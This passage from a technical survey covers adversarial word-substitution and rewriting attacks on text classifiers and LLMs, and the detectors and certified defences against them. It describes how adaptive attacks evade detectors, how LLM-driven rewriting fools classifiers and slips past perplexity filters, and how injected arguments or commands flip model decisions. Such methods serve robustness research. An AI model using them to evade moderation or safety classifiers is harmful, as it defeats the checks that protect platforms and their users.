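GPS may avoid much of this problem by masking words one at a time and training on both altered and unaltered texts. Attribution can therefore work well when a defender has examples of attacks to train on. Without such examples, looking for words that don't fit seems safer. Neither team tested the other's detector, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

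### A separate test

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own detectors. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) ran three existing detectors on ordinary PWWS attacks, using three or four classifiers per dataset. The accuracy figures come from equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, and the false positive rates from ordinary test texts, including some that the classifiers mislabelled. The ranges show the differences between classifiers.

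| Dataset | WDR: accuracy | WDR: false positives | FGWS: accuracy | FGWS: false positives | UAPAD: accuracy | UAPAD: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92–94% | 11–15% | 89–92% | 12–20% | 91–94% | 10–15% |
| IMDb | 80–88% | 9–20% | 82–91% | 8–14% | 70–77% | 13–31% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 56–77% | 23–45% | 82–84% | 9–24% | 79–81% | 17–31% |
| SST-2 | 73–81% | 26–43% | 82% | 9–16% | 82–83% | 16–43% |

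The SST-2 row leaves out DistilBERT, which classified only 55.7% of the original sentences correctly.

FGWS was more accurate than WDR in 10 of Rusert's 14 comparisons, but Mosca and colleagues had found WDR better in most of theirs. The choice of attack probably explains much of this difference. Rusert used only PWWS, which often inserts rare words that FGWS can find, whereas WDR's largest advantage had been on BAE. WDR again did poorly on single sentences, even though Rusert trained a new detector for each dataset. UAPAD's figures may be slightly too high, because Rusert chose the strength that gave the best accuracy for each classifier.

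The next table compares what the detectors need. Only the AUCs come from the same set of tests, run by Zhu and colleagues. The other results come from different texts and classifiers, so they do not reliably rank the detectors.

| Detector | Access to the classifier | Altered texts needed | Classifier runs per text | Results on word substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | Black-box | To set a threshold | 2 | AUC 0.70–0.91 |
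| WDR | Black-box, with logits | For training | 1 per word, plus 1 | AUC 0.95–0.98 |
| RDE | White-box | None | 1 | AUC 0.94–0.98 |
| LID | White-box | For training | 1 | Accuracy 58–84% |
| MDRE | Black-box | For training | 1, plus 4 other models | Accuracy 63–76% |
| TextShield | White-box | For training | Several, with gradients | F1 90–98% |
| UAPAD | White-box | None | 2 | Accuracy 70–94% |
| GPS | White-box | For training | About 21, with gradients | Accuracy 76–92% |
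| RTD-Guard | Black-box, with probabilities | None | 2, plus ELECTRA | AUC 0.97–0.99 |

### 95 correct warnings and 10,490 false ones

In one test on IMDb, WDR caught 95.2% of altered reviews and wrongly flagged 10.5% of unaltered ones. Suppose a website uses this detector on 100,000 reviews, 100 of which are altered.

| | Altered | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews received | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 10,490 |
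| Not flagged | 5 | 89,410 |

Fewer than 1% of the warnings are correct. At one minute per flagged review, moderators would spend 176 hours finding 95 altered reviews.

Mosca and colleagues suggest a lower decision threshold where missed attacks would be disastrous, especially if attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. At their lowest threshold, the detector caught 98.4% of altered reviews and flagged 17.7% of unaltered ones. On this website, it would find three more altered reviews and raise about 7,200 more false alarms.

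Even perfect recall would add only five correct warnings. The false positive rate would have to fall from 10.5% to about 0.1% for half of all warnings to be correct at the original recall. The results for RTD-Guard and competing detectors at a 10% false positive rate don't show how many attacks they would catch at 0.1%. The share of attacks caught can drop steeply at lower false positive rates, as it did for the image detector ML-LOO.

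A false-alarm rate of 10% also makes it hard to tell whether a detector recognizes attacks or just wrong predictions. The BERT classifier for AG News was right on 92.5% of unaltered texts. A program that flagged all the classifier's wrong predictions would catch every successful attack and flag only 7.5% of unaltered texts. It would have perfect recall at a false-alarm rate of 10% without distinguishing attacks from ordinary mistakes. Some of its false alarms would still be useful to a website that also wanted to correct those mistakes.

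The same WDR detector would be much more useful during a concentrated attack. If one review in ten were altered, it would raise 9,520 correct warnings and 9,450 false ones.

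## Is detecting attacks easier than building a classifier that resists them?

Detecting familiar attacks is easier than building a classifier that resists attacks, but detecting every attack of a given size is almost as hard, because anyone with such a detector could use it to build a classifier that resists attacks half as large. Researchers have built text classifiers that are mathematically guaranteed to resist some attacks, but each guarantee covers either a fixed list of synonyms or a small number of changed words.

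### Attackers who know about the detector

Researchers measured the detection rates of WDR, RTD-Guard and the Shapley detectors on attacks such as PWWS and TextFooler, which don't try to evade detectors. These attacks stop at the first text that fools the classifier. Many other texts may also fool it, and an attacker who knows about the detector can look for one that fools the detector too.

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that any proposed defence must be tested this way, since it must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. The paper also recommends scoring each input by the attack that works best on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the inputs, but on different halves. Accuracy averaged over the two attacks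 is 50%, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten image detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported. They then designed attacks against each detector, and these defeated all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

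One of the ten was a network with an extra class for altered images. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. An attack that was designed to evade it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. The best detector measured how much the classifier's answer varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took changes about five times as large, but they were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties thought to mark altered images came from particular attacks, and that no known property separates altered images from ordinary ones.

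The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks then rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). These tests were often too weak. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended model. The designers had often reused an adaptive attack made for an older defence. No single attack would have worked on all 13, so a standard set of attacks cannot replace a close study of each defence.

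Text detectors have received less of this scrutiny. Mosca and colleagues left adaptive tests of WDR to later work, as Fidel and colleagues had done for their image detector. Rusert found in 2025 that an attacker can make text detectors raise false alarms. Work on an attack called AdvChar found that a classifier's explanations can still look normal during an attack.

### How a detector becomes a classifier

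Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt strong detection results. Treat a classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is reliable within distance ε of an ordinary input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Such a system yields a classifier that always answers:

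1. If the system labels the input, return that label.
2. If the system rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the system does label, and return that label.

This classifier is correct on every input x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the system labels x̂, the label is correct because x̂ is also within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search must find an input that the system labels, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system labels x. The search may find another input x′ first, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, so its label is also correct.

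Error-correcting codes work in the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The reverse also holds. A classifier that is correct within ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is reliable within ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of that input.

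Searching every image within ε/2 is impractical, so the construction is mainly a way to test whether a detector's results are plausible. Evidence from images suggests that a lack of data limits resistant classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A very robust classifier would therefore be a breakthrough even if it were extremely slow. Tramèr examined 14 published image detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied such a breakthrough, which none of their designers had claimed. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of a size at which the best known classifier scored 30%. Other researchers had already broken several of the 14 with stronger attacks.

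For most of these comparisons, Tramèr started from 100% and subtracted the classifier's ordinary error rate, the detector's false positive rate and the share of attacks it missed. In one test on IMDb, WDR missed 4.8% of altered reviews and flagged 10.5% of unaltered ones. If the classifier also mislabels 8% of ordinary reviews, the same calculation gives 76.7%. Some resistant text classifiers score about as high, so WDR's result is plausible. But the test used fixed attacks, so it provides little evidence of how well WDR would detect adaptive ones.

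Certified results for images match the factor of two almost exactly. On CIFAR-10, a leading certified classifier was provably correct on 39% of images when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. A certified detector reached 37% for changes up to twice as large, 8/255.

### From distances to words

The proof extends to text if distance means the number of changed words, though Tramèr does not apply it to text. A detector that is reliable against k substitutions then yields a classifier that is correct against k/2, rounded down. For example, a detector that is reliable against five substitutions yields a classifier that is correct against two.

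The search is also finite. With ten substitutes per word and 1,000 texts checked per second, trying every combination of up to three substitutions would take minutes for a 20-word sentence but about 19 days for a 215-word review.

The proof needs more care for text than for images, because a synonym of a word's synonym may not be a synonym of the original word. Suppose an attacker replaces "good" with "fine" and the detector rejects the result. The search might then replace "fine" with "thin". The attacker could not have replaced "good" with "thin" directly, so the detector may mislabel the new text even if it is reliable against every permitted attack. The search must also be able to return from "fine" to "good", so if "fine" is listed as a synonym of "good", "good" must also be listed as a synonym of "fine".

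Both problems disappear if the lists are symmetric and the detector stays reliable when each of the k changed words is up to two synonym steps from the original. This is a much stronger requirement than reliability against ordinary synonyms. When Jia and colleagues followed chains of synonyms as far as they went, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

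### Training on the worst substitutions

Adversarial training makes the classifier itself more resistant by training it on the most damaging inputs that an attack can find. It looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average of

max J(x′, y)

over the training data, where the maximum is over all permitted versions x′ of each input x. For images, PGD finds a damaging x′ quickly. For text, running a full attack at every training step takes too long, and random substitutions miss most of the dangerous combinations. Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of each IMDb review to the training data. Their best classifier trained this way still scored only 35.2% under the genetic attack.

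Adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC), from Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, makes the search continuous. It represents each word by a weighted average of the embeddings of that word and its synonyms:

v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T

The weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. All such averages form the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex region that contains them. For two words, the hull is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. Gradients show which weights raise the loss most, and the classifier trains on the average those weights produce.

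Most points in the hull match no word, so ASCC adds a penalty that pushes the weight towards a single synonym. In one test, the penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%. The next table shows how much the shape of the region mattered for an LSTM on IMDb.

| Region used in training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.0% | 0.2% |
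| Ball around the embeddings | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box around each word's synonyms | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Convex hull of each word's synonyms | 79.0% | 77.1% |

A ball can leave out some synonyms, while a box includes many points far from any of them. Training also changes the embeddings. When Dong and colleagues started an ordinary LSTM from the embeddings ASCC learned, it scored 73.4% under attack with no other defence. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from how the model represents synonyms.

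Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, describe a related method, Dirichlet neighborhood ensemble (DNE), which samples random points in the hull and uses gradients to find more damaging ones nearby. Neither ASCC nor DNE guarantees robustness, because training covers only some of the points. Zeng and colleagues note that models trained this way often fail under stronger attacks.

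More recent work supports this concern. In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues tested retrievers, rerankers and the reward models used to train chatbots. They found that training against one kind of attack often gave poor protection against others. Resistance to word swaps, for example, did little to stop attacks that inserted whole sentences. Combining typos, HotFlip swaps, PGD steps and inserted text in training could protect better than any single method, even against the attack that method targeted, and could also improve the models' ordinary performance. They did not test classifiers, so the size of the benefit for them is unknown. Models also looked more robust than they were when the attacker had a small search budget.

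### One code for each group of synonyms

Synonym encoding gives all the words in a group of synonyms the same code before the text is passed to the classifier. Swapping words within a group therefore changes neither the classifier's input nor its prediction.

The groups are hard to choose. If they follow every chain of synonyms, "good" and "bad" share a code and the classifier loses information it needs. Smaller groups separate some synonyms, which an attacker can then still swap. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports that a CNN with synonym encoding scored 87.6% on ordinary IMDb reviews but 62.2% under PWWS. That is far better than the 0.6% an undefended CNN scored, but the drop shows that many harmful swaps crossed the groups.

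### Bounds that cover every combination

Jia and colleagues obtain certified robustness with interval bound propagation. They draw a box around the embeddings of each word and its substitutes, then calculate the lowest and highest values that each unit in the network could take. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no permitted substitution can change the label.

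Suppose a word has one synonym and their embeddings are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). For a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂, the lowest value in the box is 2 · 0.2 − 0.4 = 0 and the highest is 2 · 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. The two real words give 0.3 and 0.6. The bounds are correct but too wide, because the box also contains points such as (0.2, 0.4) that match neither word. Each later layer starts from these wide bounds and can widen them further.

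Jia and colleagues therefore train the classifier to lower the worst loss that the bounds allow. This training raised the share of IMDb reviews on which they could certify a CNN from 0.1% to 74.2%. The genetic attack left the trained CNN's accuracy at 75.0%, and no attack limited to the same substitutes could have lowered it much further. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

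Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 89% to 81%. The guarantee also covers at most eight substitutes per word. These come from the word's neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, and a language model removes those that fit the context badly. The method does not extend to BERT because, as *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) explains, the width of the bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers.

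### Guarantees from a vote

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the classifier's outputs. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) creates many random versions of a text by replacing each word with one from a set of up to 100 related words. The classifier labels every version, and SAFER returns the most common label.

If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the two words' sets of related words largely overlap, so the random versions are mostly the same as before. For each word, let q be the smallest overlap between its set and that of any of its synonyms. An attack can change the share of votes for a class by at most 1 minus the product of the q values of the words it may change.

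Suppose three words in a text have synonyms, with overlaps of 95%, 90% and 90%. The product is 0.77, so an attack can move each vote share by at most 23 percentage points. If 80% of the votes are for "positive" and 20% for "negative", the worst possible result is 57% to 43%, and the label stays the same. In practice, SAFER estimates the shares from a sample of versions, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

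The size of the sets of related words involves a trade-off, as these results for a CNN on IMDb show.

| Related words per word | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.4% on IMDb with BERT. On the same dataset, TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. But SAFER's guarantee covers only synonyms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and TextFooler normally accepts synonyms down to 0.7, so the attack could choose words outside the guarantee.

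Certified accuracy also varies with the dataset and the details of the test. On Amazon reviews, SAFER's certified accuracy with a CNN was only 24.9%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.5% on IMDb for its own method, 7.2 points above the next best method in its comparison. However, Ye and colleagues had already published a higher figure.

### Guarantees without a synonym list

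RanMASK, the method of Zeng and colleagues, needs no synonym list. Like the classifiers that EnsembleSHAP explains, it takes a vote over many randomly masked versions of a text. Most of these versions hide some or all of the words that an attacker changed. If a text has n words, m of them stay visible and the attacker changed d, the chance that at least one changed word is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, m) / C(n, m)

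where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m words from n. Let p be the share of votes for the correct class on the original text, and β the same share among versions that show at least one of the d positions. The label cannot change if p − βΔ > 0.5.

For a 40-word text with 4 visible words and 5 changed ones, Δ is 0.43. If p is 0.95, the correct class keeps at least 52% of the vote even in the worst case, where β is 1. With 20 visible words, Δ rises to 0.98 and no guarantee against five changes is possible. RanMASK therefore has to hide most of the text, which lowers accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK is 96.2% accurate on AG News when it masks 40% of the words, and the median guarantee covers one changed word. At 90% masking, accuracy falls to 91.1% and the median guarantee rises to five words.

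*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reports weaker results from its own run of RanMASK. The median guarantee was two words on both AG News and IMDb, where reviews average 231 words. On IMDb, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 93.5% to 86.9%.

They also point out that a single inserted word voids any guarantee limited to substitutions. Their method deletes words at random instead of masking them, so its guarantee also covers insertions and deletions. On IMDb, its median was also two edits, and its accuracy was 88.3%. *RobustMask* (2025) has since applied random masking to models that rank search results.

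A guarantee against any replacement covers typos and rare synonyms, but also opposites. If a classifier's label for a short review stays the same however any two words are replaced, it stays the same when someone replaces "good" with "bad", and the classifier is then wrong about the new review. This matters less for classifying news by topic, because the topic seldom depends on a few words.

Such a classifier can also serve as a detector for twice as many changes, in line with Tramèr's reduction. Suppose the system rejects every text whose label it cannot guarantee against two changes. If an attacker changes four words of a review that has this guarantee, some text lies two changes from both the original and the altered review. The original's guarantee ensures that this middle text gets the correct label. If the system accepts the altered review, that review has a guarantee too, so it must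 share the middle text's label, which is correct. However, the system also rejects every ordinary review without a two-word guarantee. With a median guarantee of two words, that could be almost half of them.

### The figures from June 2026

The most recent of these methods is the smooth growth bound tensor (S-GBT), which Bouri and colleagues published in June 2026. It extends *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which introduced growth bound matrices (GBM) to limit how steeply a classifier's outputs change with its inputs. S-GBT also limits how quickly that steepness changes. If a substitution changes the embeddings by δ, the change in an output F satisfies

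|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

where M limits the slopes and T limits the curvature. Training makes both small.

The formula does not support Bouri and colleagues' claim that the resulting guarantees are tighter than before. M limits the slope at every permitted point, so the first sum already bounds the whole change, provided the points between x and x′ are permitted too. The second sum can only make the bound looser. Any advantage of S-GBT must therefore come from its effect on training.

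They report a "certified robust accuracy" of up to 90.7%. This is the accuracy under one of three fixed attacks (PWWS, a genetic search and a particle swarm), so a stronger attack might lower it. It also counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The last column below gives the lowest of the three results as a share of all texts. Yahoo! Answers is a dataset of questions on ten topics.

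| Dataset and classifier | Ordinary training, no attack | S-GBT, no attack | S-GBT under attack, correctly labelled texts | S-GBT under attack, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, CNN | 89.7% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 64% |
| IMDb, bidirectional LSTM | 89.1% | 88.4% | 85.6% | 76% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 72.6% | 63.3% | 88.6% | 56% |
| Yahoo! Answers, bidirectional LSTM | 74.7% | 66.4% | 87.5% | 58% |

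The comparison with GBM is uncertain for the same reason. GBM's lowest results in these four settings are 76.3%, 76.8%, 66.1% and 67.0%. If these figures also count only correctly labelled texts, as the paper's definition implies, S-GBT protects a larger share of all texts in three of the four settings. But every older method in the comparison scores lower under attack than on ordinary texts, as one would expect if the figures counted all texts. In that case, GBM would be ahead in all four settings.

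The results also do not extend to transformers, because Bouri and colleagues derived the bounds only for LSTMs and CNNs. They assume that the length of the text stays the same, so their method does not cover inserted or deleted words.

### Guarantees for text and for images

| Method and classifier | Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Guarantee | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, CNN | IMDb | 81% | 74.2% of reviews | Any number of words, up to 8 listed substitutes each |
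| SAFER, CNN | IMDb | 88.1% | 81.2% of reviews | Any number of words, listed synonyms only |
| SAFER, BERT | IMDb | – | 87.4% of reviews | Any number of words, listed synonyms only |
| RanMASK, RoBERTa | IMDb | 86.9% | Median of 2 words | Any replacement |
| CERT-ED, RoBERTa | IMDb | 88.3% | Median of 2 edits | Any replacement, insertion or deletion |
| Certified image classifier | CIFAR-10 | – | 39% of images | Any change of up to 4/255 per value |

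The certified accuracies for text are much higher than the one for images, but the tasks differ. A program that calls every IMDb review positive has a certified accuracy of 50%, because half of the reviews are positive. A program that always gives the same answer on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, reaches 10%.

The permitted changes differ too. Jia and colleagues compare their setting to L∞ attacks on images, since the attacker may change every word a little. RanMASK adapts a method that hides random pixels, and its guarantee resembles an L0 limit, which caps the number of changes. On IMDb, that guarantee covers a median of about 10¹⁴ texts, while the list Jia and colleagues use permits a median of 10³¹ versions. But most of those 10¹⁴ texts contain replacements that no careful attacker would use.

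An image guarantee is easier to interpret than one based on a synonym list, because a change within 4/255 very rarely alters what a picture shows. An attacker with a different thesaurus can use words that aren't on the list, and some words on the list may change a text's meaning so much that its label should change too.

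## Are large language models fooled by word substitutions?

Synonym swaps seldom fool capable language models when the altered text must keep its correct label. In a careful test from 2026, swaps changed 9% of one commercial model's correct decisions, while adding a false argument changed 77%. Rewriting the text with a language model is also much more effective than swapping synonyms, and it leaves fewer signs for a detector to find.

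A large language model can classify a text without training for the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt that describes the classes and includes the text, and the model answers with a class. The attacks below try to make the model choose the wrong class. Attempts to make a chatbot produce forbidden output have a different goal and need different tests.

### Synonyms and arguments

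Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, tested Jev, a language model that returns decisions instead of text. Given a text and a question about it, Jev returns one of several options, a level on a scale, or the probability that a statement is true. They collected 862 questions and attacked only those that Jev answered correctly. In most attacks, a second language model proposed edits repeatedly, using the changes in Jev's output to guide its next attempt. Language models then reviewed the edits and removed those that changed the question's correct answer.

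The table shows the share of correct decisions that some of the attacks changed. The eight open models received texts made to attack Jev, so attacks aimed directly at them would probably change more of their correct decisions.

| Change to the text | Jev | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of one passage | 8.0% | 5.3–13.6% |
| Synonym swaps | 9.1% | 3.2–10.4% |
| Character edits | 24.1% | 6.7–12.7% |
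| Someone's opinion about the answer | 57.5% | 53.8–90.8% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 55.0–96.0% |
| Command to give a wrong answer | 92.0% | 52.8–89.7% |

In one example, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and the correct category is "limit". Jev kept this answer with full confidence after character edits, synonym swaps and a paraphrase. When the attack added an argument that the answer must be the account balance, Jev switched to "balance" with at least 96% confidence.

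The 9.1% is far below the 85% to 95% that the original TextFooler achieved against BERT, but within the 5% to 15% it achieved under stricter limits on meaning and grammar. Much of the gap may therefore come from stricter tests rather than better models. The choice of questions may also have helped Jev. For 586 of them, the reference answer was Jev's own answer, which had stayed stable over ten runs, and such answers are probably harder to flip than borderline ones.

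Low confidence exposes only some of the attacks. Hu and colleagues simulated a service that acts on a decision only if Jev's confidence is at least 80%. The attacks pushed 41% of the previously correct, confident decisions below this threshold, but 23.5% of those that stayed above it were then wrong.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models

Small language models can be easier to fool than BERT when they are prompted to classify text. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran word-substitution attacks that used only the model's predicted labels and up to 100 queries per text. Their own attack searches for a small group of words that keeps the prediction the same even when other words change, then replaces words in that group with close neighbours. The table shows its success rates.

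| Victim | Yelp | Yahoo! Answers | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 8.6% | 37.1% | 33.5% | 11.7% | 32.4% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 9.7% | 39.7% | 47.5% | 15.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 3.9% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, zero-shot | 16.1% | 93.5% | 44.1% | 21.8% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 39.8% | 88.7% | 62.2% | 34.9% | 54.6% |

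Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 harder to fool on every dataset. Without it, even the weakest of the eight attacks tested succeeded on 82.7% of the Yahoo! Answers questions. The model was probably already unsure about many of these questions, since there are ten topics and a question can fit more than one.

The low rates on Yelp are partly due to the small query budget, as attacks on long reviews often use several hundred queries. Some of the successes may also be invalid. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the attack picked out "hard" and "resist", and Liang and colleagues say that changing these words destroys the positive sentiment. If readers agree, the altered sentence is not an adversarial example.

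*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested another label-only synonym attack on six models, from BERT to GPT-4o, and reported that the attack beat older ones of this kind. This comparison is between attacks, so it does not show whether GPT-4o is harder to fool than BERT.

### Texts rewritten by a language model

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite whole texts. One model explains why the classifier chose its label, and others use the explanation to rewrite the text and check that its meaning is still similar. The attack can repeat these steps up to eight times.

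The first two columns of results show how often the rewriting fooled each model. The last column shows how often the texts that fooled GPT-4o also fooled a classifier that was not used in the attack.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | Transfer from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% | 86.3% |
| Spam, second dataset | 47.4% | 61.3% | 99.3% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% | 68.5% |
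| Hate speech | 96.8% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 100% | 72.0% |

An older attack, which follows fixed instructions to make typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase, never succeeded on more than 1.2% of the texts. It does not adapt to each text, so it is a weaker test than a search such as TextFooler's.

The highest rates are the least reliable. When Sultana and colleagues read the rewritten texts, they found that hateful and toxic comments had become less aggressive, that spam often lacked its links and phone numbers, and that some fake news contained invented scenarios. If a comment is no longer hateful, the classifier's new label is correct. This could also explain the perfect transfer, because any good classifier would give such a comment the new label.

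*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence before they judge a political claim. The attacker saw only "true" or "false" and had ten attempts per claim. Rewriting the claims succeeded 40.3% of the time against a system built on GPT-4o-mini, 30.4% against one built on Qwen2-VL-72B and 20.0% against Perplexity's Sonar model. Four attacks that change words or characters, including TextFooler, succeeded at most 3.9% of the time on these systems.

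That comparison gives rewriting an advantage. The four older attacks need probabilities, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues prepared the altered claims on a separate RoBERTa model. They also limited each attack to ten queries, far fewer than TextFooler normally uses.

The rewritten claims had to pass automatic checks of meaning, but people did not judge the successful ones. These contained more hedging words, such as "might" and "reportedly". Adding such a word can make a false claim true, so some of the fact-checkers' new answers may have been right.

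Repeated attempts can also succeed by luck if a model's answers vary. If a classifier gave a wrong answer at random 2% of the time, ten attempts would produce at least one error in 18% of cases. To check for this, Hu and colleagues sent Jev the unchanged requests again, and only 0.17% of the answers were wrong. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that their error margins don't include this randomness.

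*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on emails in English and in translation into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The models caught at least as large a share of phishing emails in the translated versions as in English, but they raised more false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English and 30.6% in Bangla.

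### Why rewriting leaves fewer signs

A language model usually writes common words that fit together, so its rewritten sentences contain few of the rare or ill-fitting words that many detectors look for. WDR and the Shapley detectors rely instead on the effects of single words. If the new label depends on the phrasing of the whole sentence, removing one word may not restore the old label. This last point is an inference, because neither Sultana and colleagues nor Bethany and colleagues tested such detectors.

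The original political claims had an average perplexity of 207, while the successful rewrites averaged between 73 and 111, depending on the target. A filter that flags unusual text would therefore be more likely to flag the originals. Sultana and colleagues tested a perplexity filter set to a false positive rate of 1%. On every task, it missed at least 94% of the texts that had fooled GPT-4o.

Asking a language model to spot the altered texts worked no better. This method missed 92% to 100% of them and flagged up to 32% of the originals. On hate speech, GPT-4o flagged 21% of the originals but only 1% of the rewritten texts, perhaps because it reacted to offensive wording that the rewriting had softened. The same method caught every injected command with no false alarms.

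Changing the text before classification helped in some cases. When Sultana and colleagues paraphrased the altered texts again, they corrected at most 25% of the errors caused by their main attack. Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify each claim first, which cut the attack's success rate from 40.3% to 20.8% on the system using GPT-4o-mini and from 30.4% to 10.6% on the one using Qwen2-VL-72B.

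Word-level detectors are also less practical for large models. WDR would need 216 calls to a large language model for an average IMDb review, and it uses logits, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Does size bring robustness?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of different sizes as classifiers and attacked them by appending a short string of tokens to each text. On IMDb, one attack fooled a model with 7.6 million parameters almost every time, but it fooled a model with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. On a spam task, the same attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. They conclude that size alone does not guarantee robustness.

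Larger models needed fewer examples for adversarial training to work, but the training took more computation. At every model size tested, an attacker could keep the same success rate while increasing computation more slowly than the defender did.

These were not synonym attacks, but Howe and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yang and others that found larger models resisted substitutions somewhat better. Liang and colleagues got mixed results. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, was harder to fool than BERT on four of five datasets, but so was DistilBERT, which is smaller than BERT.

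Newer models aren't always more robust. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) reports that an instruction injected at the end of a text lowered GPT-5's accuracy at classifying sentiment from 93.0% to 47.5%, but GPT-4o's only from 90.5% to 85.0%. There appear to be no published measurements of how often synonym swaps alone fool the leading general-purpose models of late 2026.

### Small classifiers in moderation and spam filtering

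Small fine-tuned classifiers are still vulnerable to word substitutions. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* tested how well BERT recognizes rumours in PHEME, a dataset of tweets about news events. The table gives attack success rates without a defence and with three defences. The defences in the last two columns use a language model to write several paraphrases of each tweet, then average the predictions for all the versions.

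| Attack | BERT, no defence | Adversarial training | Paraphrases, BERT | Paraphrases, five classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 56.9% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| Synonym swaps | 58.3% | 48.7% | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| Edits taken from a language model's rewriting | 43.6% | 39.7% | 23.3% | 15.0% |
| Mixed edits | 75.0% | 63.4% | 31.9% | 19.7% |

Synonym swaps worked better against undefended BERT than a language model's edits did. The swaps came from the adjusted TextFooler, which had succeeded far less often on other tasks. Rumours may differ from other news more subtly than praise differs from criticism, which would leave more tweets close to the classifier's decision boundary.

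Averaging over paraphrases helps because an altered text often stops fooling the classifier when it is reworded. However, the system must run a language model on every post. All four attacks already existed, so a new one designed to defeat the averaging might succeed more often.

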